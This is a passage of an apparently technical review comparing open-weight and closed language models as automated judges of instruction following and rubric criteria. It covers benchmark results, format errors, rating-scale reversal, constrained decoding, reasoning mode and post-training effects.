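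The two benchmarks also presented constraints differently. IF-RewardBench asked for verdicts on the whole checklist at once, which saves money but may lower accuracy. In a separate experiment with explanations before each verdict, Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with one constraint at a time and 70.4% with the whole checklist. The true difference is probably smaller, because GPT-4.1's own verdicts on single constraints had helped to set the labels for the easy items. Qwen2.5 32B, which had no part in the labels, still improved from 69.9% with the whole checklist to 77.4% with one constraint at a time.

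### Results from newer models

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues tested a newer generation of models in June 2026. Their 2,458 yes-or-no criteria apply to long research reports and to long records of everything a coding agent did during a task. People labelled every item, and two independent sets of labels had a kappa of 0.81. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent. Its last column covers only the coding criteria about system and project rules, which are the closest to instruction following.

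| Judge | Access | Research reports | Coding records | Coding rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94.5 | 90.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 94.7 | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 91.7 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91.4 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 92.2 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 91.5 | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 90.8 | 83.8 | 81.0 |
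| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 88.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 89.8 | 74.0 | 70.2 |

On research reports, the best open judges match every closed judge here except Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between open and closed judges widens again on coding records, which are about seven times as long on average. Kimi K2.6 is five points behind GPT-5.4 overall but less than two points behind the best judge on rules. With human labels and longer texts, gpt-oss-120b falls well behind GPT-5.4, which makes its result a useful check on RubricEval.

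The gap may look smaller here partly because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or a matter of taste. Those criteria probably included the kinds of requirement on which IF-RewardBench found judges furthest behind people.

Peng and colleagues found two common errors. Judges sometimes accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, or added a demand the criterion did not contain. A stricter prompt, tested on a fifth of the data, raised the coding score of Qwen3.5 27B by 11.8 points and that of gpt-oss-120b by 8.5. Some of these two judges' weakness is therefore leniency that an evaluator can correct. The same prompt lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 9.2 points, so it needs testing on each judge.

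They also confirmed that checking several criteria in one call can reduce accuracy. On coding records, every judge they tried lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes rising and sometimes falling.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested still newer models in September, all from their developers' cheaper ranges. The criteria were about the content of answers rather than constraints in an instruction. On chemistry answers, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed with the human labels 79.2% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 77.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 76.1%. On chatbots' health advice, Gemini agreed with them 79.6% of the time, DeepSeek 76.4%, and Luna 70.4%. In these results, neither the open-weight model nor the closed models were consistently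 better.

Using a closed model as a second opinion may help less than an evaluator would hope. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested the Decider, an open-weight judge from Perplexity. On the health criteria, the other three models repeated 44% of its most confident mistakes, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the mistakes had been unrelated.

The choice of judge can change a published score, even among capable judges. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses from Qwen2.5 7B against whole checklists without explanations. The responses met 55% of the requirements according to GPT-5.1 and 80% according to GPT-4o. Judging one constraint at a time with an explanation narrowed the range to 62–74%. Xu and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b on identical responses and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but left the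 ranking of models nearly the same. An open judge may therefore be good enough to decide which model follows instructions best, provided it grades them all.

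## Whether judges obey the grading instructions

A judge that understands a response can still spoil an evaluation by failing to give a verdict that a program can read or by using a different scale from the one in its prompt. Unreadable verdicts were common among early open models and are still common among very small ones, but larger open models now produce few. Both open and closed judges also misread the criteria or the scale, which is harder to notice.

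### Verdicts that a program cannot read

In the MT-Bench paper, Vicuna-13B made many format errors, most often when Zheng and colleagues asked for two scores instead of a letter. The closed judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude, made no format errors with that prompt and had error rates of at most 3.8% with the others. Better formatting alone would not have made Vicuna a good judge. With the default prompt, it gave the same verdict in both orders of the compared answers in only 15.0% of cases, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4. Among cases where Vicuna's output was readable, the figure was still only about 19%.

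By 2024 most models could give a short label on request. In Bavaresco and colleagues' JUDGE-BENCH, eight of the eleven models gave a valid answer about 99% of the time or more. The other three, all open, were Command R (95%), OLMo-7B (84%) and Starling-7B (70%). They did worse even though the open models could use up to 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and the closed models only 5.

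Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones, which makes it hard to tell a bad judge from one that answers in the wrong form. Starling-7B had a kappa of 0.28 on LLMBar's 100 natural pairs, but only 33% of its answers there were valid. Random choices between two responses contribute a kappa of about 0 on average, so the valid answers alone would have a kappa of roughly 0.28 / 0.33, or 0.85, about the same as GPT-4o's 0.84. This estimate is extremely uncertain because it rests on about 33 real answers and 67 random ones, and Starling may have answered only the easier pairs. Mistral 7B, by contrast, gave only valid answers but usually chose the wrong response on the adversarial pairs.

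Closed models can also fail to give a verdict, especially on sensitive subjects. On a JUDGE-BENCH dataset about medical questions, GPT-4o gave a valid answer 35% of the time, compared with 96% for Llama 3.1 70B and 100% for Mistral 7B. Models often refused, copied parts of the prompt or tried to help the person with the medical problem. A model trained to be careful and helpful in conversation may therefore be less useful as a judge of medical conversations.

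Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, asked 37 models to judge 15 harmless items and return the verdict in various formats, such as double brackets or JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Nearly all models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could include valid JSON in their output, but only a few consistently returned JSON and nothing else. The researchers excluded seven small open models that failed the test. They kept the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also struggled, sometimes leaving out closing brackets or adding spaces inside labels, and adapted their program to tolerate the mistakes. That was sensible, but it shows that the size of a format gap depends partly on which errors the researchers' software accepts.

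The remaining models then judged a larger collection of 534 items, most of them about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, illegal or otherwise undesirable. Most of the 12 finalists formatted about 99% of their verdicts correctly. Open and closed judges differed most clearly on the 34 items about jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Each of these items contained two questions and two answers. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, open models of up to 32 billion parameters often formatted only 74–85% of their verdicts correctly, while all the closed models followed the format reliably. Open judges that handle simple formats well can apparently still fail to follow them when the material and the instructions are both complicated.

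Some other failures had little to do with whether the model was open. GPT-4o, the Gemini models and especially Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful material. Biskupski and Kleber had to leave out OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because the company's content filters blocked too many items. GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral NeMo 12B sometimes returned the label "somewhat_similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not_similar". A program must reject that label, though it may be a reasonable answer when two statements are somewhat similar.

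### How much the instructions change the verdict

A judge may return a readable verdict that depends little on the rubric. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared four levels of instruction on eight datasets with human scores for 34 criteria, such as fluency, surprise and logical correctness. The first level used no grading prompt and instead scored texts by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, with lower perplexity counted as better. The second prompted the judge to rate quality from 1 to 5. The third added the name of a criterion, and the fourth added its definition and a description of each score.

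The table shows Pearson correlations with the human scores. Perplexity figures are available only for the open models.

| Judge | Access | Perplexity, no prompt | "Rate the quality" | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
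| Phi-3 Medium | Open-weight | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | Open-weight | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | Open-weight | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped every model except Mistral. Adding the full rubric made almost no further difference for GPT-4 Turbo and helped Llama 3 70B a little. It helped Llama 3 8B and Mistral much more, but made Phi-3 worse. Llama 3 8B with the full rubric did about as well as Llama 3 70B with only the criterion's name. Mistral's perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model, always agreed with human ratings better than the scores it gave when asked for a judgment.

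GPT-4 Turbo may have followed the rubric despite its flat result, since a rubric that describes what the model would have rewarded anyway would not change its scores. The averages also obscure large effects on some criteria. Full rubrics helped most with criteria about how engaging a text was, such as surprise, where a judge is less likely to share the annotators' definition. But on metacognition, the average correlation across judges fell from 0.436 with only the criterion's name to 0.330 with the full rubric.

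On logical correctness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's scores, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 Turbo gave low scores to wrong answers, while the other models gave nearly everything a high score. Those models may have missed the errors rather than failed to use the whole scale, in which case a clearer description of a score of 1 would not help much.

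Biskupski and Kleber found almost the opposite. Extra guidance, such as examples of how to reach a judgment, helped most of their larger models but few of the smaller ones. GPT-4o had the best result, an F1 score of 0.96 with a step-by-step prompt. In their conclusion they put the dividing line at 14 billion parameters, but in their more detailed discussion they limit the benefit to models with at least 32 billion and Qwen2.5 14B. Two closed models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better with simpler prompts, so whether a model's weights are open does not explain the pattern.

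The two studies probably disagree because they added different things to the judge's prompt. Murugadoss and colleagues told the judge what each score meant, which a small model may not know. The most complicated prompts in the later study also told the judge how to work through the task, and a small model can easily make mistakes in a long procedure. Some smaller models in that study did well with a prompt that only spelled out the criteria in more detail. The later study also checked yes-or-no verdicts against one person's labels, so small differences between its prompts deserve little weight.

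Extra instructions can also make a judge focus on the wrong criteria. Liu and colleagues found that long prompts about overall quality made judges worse at telling whether a response had followed its instructions. Evaluators should therefore test a longer prompt on labelled examples before adopting it.

### The same questions in a different arrangement

A judge that follows its instructions should give the same verdict when only the layout of those instructions changes. *MCJudgeBench*, which Lee and colleagues published in May 2026, tests this on 141 instructions with 653 constraints. Judges label each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". Three human annotators supplied the correct labels, and their agreement on the tenth of the instructions they all labeled had a kappa of 0.88.

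The researchers reordered the constraints in the prompt, presented them in a different list format, or moved the prompt's sections around, while keeping the text of the constraints the same. For these tests they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0. In a separate test they ran the identical prompt five times at a temperature of 1.

The table shows results without reasoning mode, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran only with it. The F1 column averages the F1 scores for the three labels. The last column is the share of constraints on which the five runs did not all agree. The bottom row shows the scores a judge would get if it always answered "yes".

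| Judge | Access | Accuracy | Mean F1 | Verdicts changed by new layout | Same, counting unreadable outputs | Changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.858 | 0.598 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed | 0.855 | 0.518 | 5.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 0.822 | 0.585 | 5.7% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0.821 | 0.607 | 6.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
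| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Open-weight | 0.853 | 0.529 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open-weight | 0.770 | 0.441 | 10.5% | 27.6% | 35.4% |
| Always "yes" | – | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because 555 of the 653 correct labels are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would be perfectly stable and have an accuracy of 0.850, almost the same as Qwen3.5-4B's 0.853 and well above GPT-5.2's 0.775. The mean F1 scores show that every model did at least some real judging, and that Qwen3.5-4B was clearly behind the best closed judges. Qwen3.5-4B may have had a small advantage, because an earlier model from the same family wrote the responses.

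Changing the layout caused Llama 3.2 3B far more trouble with format than with judgment. If 10.5% is the rate among readable outputs, then u, the share of comparisons spoiled by an unreadable output, follows from this equation:

u + (1 − u) × 0.105 = 0.276

By this calculation, about 19% of comparisons had no usable verdict. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger, but it produced no additional failures of this kind and changed fewer verdicts than GPT-5.2, so a small open model is not necessarily fragile in this respect.

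The two open models were less consistent than the closed judges across repeated runs. At least one of their five verdicts differed on 24% and 35% of constraints, compared with 3% to 15% for the closed judges, including runs with reasoning mode. In pairwise comparisons of the runs, disagreement was 13% for Qwen3.5-4B, 18% for Llama 3.2 3B and between 2% and 8% for the closed judges. Both open models are tiny, and the study included no large ones, so it provides little evidence about judges such as gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2.6.

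For most judges, a new layout corrected about as many mistakes as it introduced. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. Without reasoning mode, 7.1% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong or the reverse, and 64% of those changes were for the worse, lowering its accuracy by about two percentage points. In a comparison of many models, the larger danger is grading different models' responses with different layouts.

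Longer checklists did not make the verdicts less stable. Most judges' verdicts changed most often on instructions with only two constraints, perhaps because each constraint covered more and left more room for doubt. Most judges also graded more leniently than the prompt prescribed. When people had chosen "partial", these judges answered "yes" more often than "partial", even though the prompt reserved "yes" for constraints that a response clearly satisfied.

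### Rating scales that run backwards

Reversing a rating scale shows more directly whether a judge follows the meaning of its rubric. On most scales 5 means excellent, but nothing prevents an evaluator from making 1 excellent and 5 very poor. German school marks, for example, also use 1 for the best work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave four open and three closed judges both versions of the scale and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They converted each reversed score back with a simple formula:

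converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

When a five-point scale is reversed, a score of 1 converts to 5. A judge that follows the instructions should give a response the same score after conversion as it would on the normal scale, but one that associates high numbers with good work will give some excellent responses a 5 on the reversed scale, which converts to a 1.

Judges can also change their scores when the prompt stays the same, even at a temperature of 0. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale twice and calculated how much lower agreement was between the normal and reversed scales than between the two normal runs. The table shows this extra disagreement that comes with reversal, in percentage points, for six of the judges. MT-Bench used a ten-point scale, which makes exact agreement harder, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

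| Judge | Access | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Open-weight | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
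| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |

The two judges most affected were Gemma 4 31B, which is open, and GPT-4o mini, which is closed. Qwen3.5 27B was about as good as the newer closed models on several benchmarks. Qwen3.5 122B, the seventh judge, did worse than the 27B version on four of the five benchmarks, so larger open judges were not always better. The figures for the closed judges have much wider margins of error, which suggests that the researchers tested those judges on far fewer items.

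Gemma 4 31B's results suggest that reliably repeating its own scores is not enough reason to choose a judge. On SummEval, Gemma gave the same score in 97.7% of repeated gradings, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.4. When the scale was reversed, agreement fell to 80.8% for Gemma and 81.9% for GPT-5.4. The reversal therefore lowered agreement by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma and 4.3 for GPT-5.4.

Gemma still ranked the systems that wrote the summaries more consistently than GPT-5.4 when the direction of the scale changed. The tau-b between its two rankings was 0.96, against 0.84 for GPT-5.4. The effect on rankings was much larger on BiGGen-Bench, where each item has its own rubric and GPT-4o mini's two rankings had a tau-b of only 0.29. The top-ranked system changed with the direction of the scale for two of the seven judges.

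Reversal usually had the least effect when the judge could check a summary's claims against the source article, and more when it had to assess coherence or relevance. It also had little effect on gpt-oss-120b's scores for instruction following in BiGGen-Bench. Other prompt changes can still affect how judges check a text against a source. In MCJudgeBench, several closed judges' decisions about faithfulness to the supplied material were among the most sensitive to the prompt's layout.

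An evaluator who always uses 5 for excellent may never encounter this problem. It matters in practice on scales for risk, errors or harm, where a high number often means something bad. A judge that reverts to treating high numbers as good could then give a dangerous answer a low score, wrongly indicating that the risk is low.

### Forcing a valid answer and reading probabilities

The surest remedy for unreadable output is constrained decoding, which makes an invalid answer impossible. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" becomes:

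P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Here the lowercase p is the model's original probability for each word. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can apply this method, but users of a closed model can apply it only if the developer's output settings allow it. The method would prevent most of the format failures of Llama 3.2 3B and the missing brackets of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

An evaluator can also use the probability of each answer instead of just the most likely answer. If two responses both receive "yes" for a warm tone, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.55, the difference can break the tie. On a scale from 1 to 5, multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an average such as 3.7. Murugadoss and colleagues did something similar by averaging 20 scores for each item.

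Neither method gives the judge knowledge that it lacks. A confident judge that misses a violation will still miss it, and in JUDGE-BENCH, Mistral 7B gave wrong answers in a valid format without such help. Forcing an answer can also hide a refusal. Suppose a model gives a 96% probability to words that begin a refusal, 3% to "yes" and 1% to "no". The forced output is "yes" with an apparent probability of 75%, although the model was very unlikely to give either verdict. The same method would turn "somewhat_similar" into one of the permitted labels and remove the sign that the rubric needs a third label. Evaluators should therefore check how often the judge gives invalid answers on its own before they force the format.

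Forcing a verdict at the start of the output also leaves the judge no room to reason first. The usual solution is to let the judge write its analysis freely and constrain only the final answer.

Zheng and colleagues tried a related approach with Vicuna-13B in 2023. They trained it on 20,000 human votes to choose among three fixed categories (first response, second response and tie), which eliminated format errors. The trained model gave the same verdict when the responses were swapped in 65.0% of cases, matching GPT-4 on the same test. The training on votes must explain much of the improvement in consistency, because restricting a model to fixed answers does not help it judge which response is better.

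Asking the judge to check its own work is less promising. When Biskupski and Kleber had six models review their first verdicts, nearly all the results got worse, some slightly and some considerably, and Qwen2.5 7B made many more format errors on the complicated items.

For reversed scales, Kim and colleagues recommend grading each response in both directions and averaging the two scores. On the three benchmarks with pairs of responses, this improved accuracy over a single grading in 17 of 21 combinations of judge and benchmark. Much of the gain may come from having two scores, since averages can include half points and so break ties. In a fairer comparison with averages of two normal gradings and of two reversed ones, the mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives for any of the four open judges on any benchmark. Averaging also does not remove a bias unless the errors in the two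 directions cancel out. Constrained decoding cannot detect this bias, because 1 and 5 are both valid answers whichever way the judge has read the scale.

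## What explains the gap: size, reasoning and timing

Publishing a model's weights does not change how it grades, so if open judges have done worse, the cause must be something else that open models have tended to share. They may have fewer parameters, weaker post-training (the later training that teaches a model to answer requests instead of continuing text), or no reasoning mode. Researchers may also have compared older open models with newer closed ones. Studies can test each of these explanations.

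| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fewer parameters | Larger models judge better than smaller ones in the same family, and open and closed models of equal size judge equally well |
| Weaker post-training | Models of the same size and age judge differently after different post-training |
| No reasoning mode | The same weights judge better with reasoning on, and the gap shrinks when both models reason |
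| Older open models | The gap shrinks between models that came out at about the same time |

Size, reasoning and age explain much of the poor performance of small and older open judges. They do not fully explain why the best open judges in IF-RewardBench did worse than the small closed model GPT-5 mini. Post-training is a likely reason for the remaining gap, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

### Larger models in the same family

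Models in the same family usually share much of their design and training data, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of size. The table shows how well judges ranked responses in IF-RewardBench when they had a checklist, and how accurate they were on the easy items in RubricEval.

| Family | IF-RewardBench, tau-b | RubricEval easy items, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B: 0.094; 72B: 0.181 | 7B: 65.2%; 32B: 76.6% |
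| Qwen3 | 8B: 0.230; 32B: 0.285 | 8B: 81.7%; 235B: 89.9% |
| Llama 3 | 8B: 0.089; 70B: 0.238 | 8B: 63.8%; 70B: 82.9% |
| GLM | 4.5-Air: 0.308; 4.6: 0.422 | – |

The larger model did better in every comparison. In the Llama and GLM comparisons, the models also differ in version. For example, the 8B Llama is version 3.1 and the 70B Llama is version 3.3.

A newer model can outperform a much larger, older one. Qwen3 8B ranked responses better than Qwen2.5 72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Qwen3's reasoning mode, which Qwen2.5 lacks, explains only part of the difference. When Wen and colleagues turned reasoning off, Qwen3 32B still scored 0.253, well above Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen3's training data or post-training must also have helped.

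Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot compare open and closed models of equal size. GPT-5 mini is the cheaper and presumably smaller version of GPT-5, yet it beat GLM-4.6, which has about 350 billion parameters. Size is therefore a poor explanation for GLM-4.6's weak results, though it is a good one for those of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Reasoning on, reasoning off and majority votes

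Turning reasoning on and off in the same model keeps its size, age and training fixed. Wen and colleagues did this with two open judges. With reasoning on, they also had each judge grade the same material several times and took the majority verdict. The table gives tau-b.

| Setting | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, no checklist | Qwen3 32B, checklist | Qwen3 32B, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
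| Reasoning off | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| Reasoning on | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Majority of three | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| Majority of five | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| Majority of nine | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

With a checklist, turning on reasoning raised GLM-4.6's score by 0.138, but it still trailed GPT-5 mini by 0.097. With GLM-4.6's reasoning off, the gap would have been 0.235, and well over half of it would have come from that setting. The published comparison had GLM-4.6's reasoning on, so a missing reasoning mode cannot explain the 0.097 gap, which may exist because GPT-5 mini reasons better.

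Reasoning helped GLM-4.6 very little without a checklist. Checking each item more carefully helps little if a judge starts from the wrong list of requirements.

A majority of five brought GLM-4.6 to 0.484, and more votes added nothing. This is still below GPT-5 mini's score from a single run, and the closed models might have improved with voting too. Voting corrects only the mistakes that change from run to run. By the earlier estimate, about 81% of GLM-4.6's individual verdicts were right. If its mistakes were independent, a majority of five would be right this often:

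0.81⁵ + 5 × 0.81⁴ × 0.19 + 10 × 0.81³ × 0.19² ≈ 0.95

The three terms are the chances of five, four and three correct verdicts. The same method puts people at about 88%, so if GLM-4.6's mistakes had been independent, voting would have made it a better judge than people, whose tau-b was 0.755. It fell far short of that, so most of its mistakes recur from one verdict to the next. Qwen3 32B gained even less from voting when it had a checklist.

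### Written reasons and separate checks

A model without a reasoning mode can still write out its reasons if the prompt asks for them. Pan and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy in the same experiment that compared separate checks with whole checklists. The table shows balanced accuracy with and without written reasons.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5 32B (open-weight) | GPT-4.1 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
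| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, reasons first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One constraint at a time, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One constraint at a time, reasons first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Having Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4.1 write reasons added 7 to 9 points, and having them check constraints separately added 7 to 12. The two models never differed by more than 6.5 points when they used the same procedure, so an unfair comparison could change which one leads. Qwen2.5 32B would lead by 14 points if it had the best procedure and GPT-4.1 the worst, and trail by 21 if the procedures were swapped. These effects of procedure may be overstated, since the models that made most of the labels also checked constraints separately.

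These gains contrast with the 2024 comparison of 38 judges, in which asking for reasoning barely affected accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Checking a stated constraint often means counting or searching, which a model can do in writing, but on LLMBar a model can write an explanation that supports the attractive but wrong response.

Other studies also find that the value of reasoning depends on the task. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. Gains were largest, relative to the extra computation, in mathematics and coding. Reasoning helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the judge worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which also used small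 Qwen3 models, reports a gain of 10.5 points from reasoning mode. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead gained 4.5 points and took 4.5 times as much computation as reasoning mode.

Larger models may benefit less from reasoning. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested judges that read both images and text. Reasoning clearly improved the 8B models. At around 30B, it made no significant difference in one model family, while in the other it improved judgments of reasoning problems but slightly worsened those of open-ended answers. GLM-4.6 is much larger than any of these models and still gained a lot from reasoning in IF-RewardBench, so size alone does not determine how much reasoning helps. Checking five or six constraints at once may be difficult enough that even a large model benefits.

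Reasoning can matter more than whether a model is open. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), where models judge code, Qwen3 8B with reasoning beat much larger open models trained specifically for judging. Models without a reasoning mode, including the closed Claude 3.5, scored below 60% on a test where guessing gives 50%.

### Does a model that follows instructions also judge them well?

If post-training explains the gap, models that learned to follow instructions better might also be better at recognising when a response has followed them. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared 15 models as writers and as judges. A model counted as a good writer if GPT-4o preferred its responses to a baseline's, and as a good judge if it agreed with GPT-4o's preferences.

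The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval's. These figures exclude the comparisons, more than half of the total, in which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the responses. With those comparisons included, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74. Even these lower figures may overstate the correlation by human standards, because a model whose preferences match GPT-4o's would place high in both rankings.

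The same researchers published scores for 23 models on two tests that do not depend on GPT-4o. One was IFEval, in which a program checks whether responses obey simple requirements such as a word count. The other measured the models' agreement with people's clear preferences between responses. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.83, but it is roughly zero among the nine models above 87% on IFEval. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but IFEval seems much more useful for ruling out weak judges than for choosing between strong ones.

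A model's ability to follow instructions can differ widely from its ability to judge text. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B scored 79.6% and 80.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but 36.5 and 63.9 as judges of human preferences, where 100 would be perfect agreement. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest IFEval score of all 23 models, 92.2%, but it missed so many instruction violations when judging responses in IF-RewardBench that its tau-b was only 0.238.

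High IFEval scores may partly reflect practice on a narrow set of requirements. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025) wrote 58 new kinds of checkable constraint and found that most models did not generalize well to them. A model that can produce the required number of paragraphs may not notice when someone else's response breaks an unfamiliar rule.

Studies of factual answers show the same difference between comparing models and predicting single verdicts. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports correlations between how well Llama, Gemma and Qwen models answer and how well they judge of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in general knowledge and 0.90 in programming. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at individual questions, having 11 judges answer each question themselves and mark other models' answers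 to it as right or wrong.

At first the link looked very strong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 0.89 for recognising correct answers when it could answer the question itself, and 0.33 when it could not. But a question that one model can answer is usually easier for others too, so most of the answers it graded in the first group were correct. A lenient judge does well on such a group whatever it knows. To separate the two effects, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation:

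r(G, J given A) = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²))

G is whether the judge could answer the question, J is whether its verdict was right, and A is whether the answer it graded was correct. Each r is the ordinary correlation between two of these. With A held fixed, the correlation between G and J was generally weak. It rose by 0.35 on average when the judge received its own answer as a reference, so a judge that can answer a question does not always use that answer when grading without a reference.

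### Evidence about post-training

In two pairs of open models, post-training is nearly the only difference. Meta attributed the improvement from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B mainly to new post-training. In Liu, Liu and Cohan's scores, the newer version gained 4.3 points on IFEval but only 0.8 at judging human preferences. Alibaba built QwQ-32B, which always reasons, from Qwen2.5 32B. On RubricEval's easy items, QwQ scored 80.4% and Qwen2.5 32B scored 76.6%, even though both had to give reasons. Better post-training can apparently improve a judge, but general improvements may carry over only slightly to judging.

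On the 50 IF-RewardBench instructions where the system prompt often contradicts the user, all seven general-purpose open models that Wen and colleagues tested did worse than chance, while both closed models did better. A general lack of ability is an unlikely cause, because GLM-4.6 was the worst of the seven on these instructions but the best open judge with a checklist. The closed models' developers may have trained them more thoroughly to follow the system prompt over the user, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

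Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, compared open and closed models on a wider range of abilities. They gave 103 models 765 prompts covering 77 kinds of task, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses from 1 to 5. They measured each gap with Hedges' g, which is essentially the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores:

g ≈ (closed average − open average) / pooled standard deviation

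The gap was 0.38 for instruction following, 0.58 for tool use and 0.65 for reasoning. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen closed-model score would beat a randomly chosen open-model score 61% of the time in instruction following and 68% of the time in reasoning. Kim and colleagues say the gap had narrowed for instruction following but not for the other two. Because they compared models at only one time, their results show that the instruction-following gap was smaller than the others but cannot show whether it had narrowed.

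This pattern could explain why open models that follow instructions well are still poor at judging whether a response follows them. Checking a response against a long list of requirements is probably more like reasoning than like following instructions. Model size also seems to matter less for following instructions than for reasoning. Among the open models with post-training, size explained 11% of the variation in instruction following and 28% in reasoning. All of these scores measure how well models write responses, so the connection with judging remains an inference.

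### Older open models against newer closed ones

The four closed judges in IF-RewardBench came out between August and December 2025, while four of the ten open ones dated from 2024. The closed judges had an average tau-b of 0.556 and the open ones 0.260, a gap of 0.296. Without the four 2024 models, the gap falls to 0.224. It falls to about 0.147 if the open group includes only GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in September and December 2025. These two were also the largest open models in the test, so the smaller gap cannot be attributed to release date alone.

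Timing does not explain the rest. GPT-5 mini came out in August 2025, before either of them, and still ranked responses better than both.

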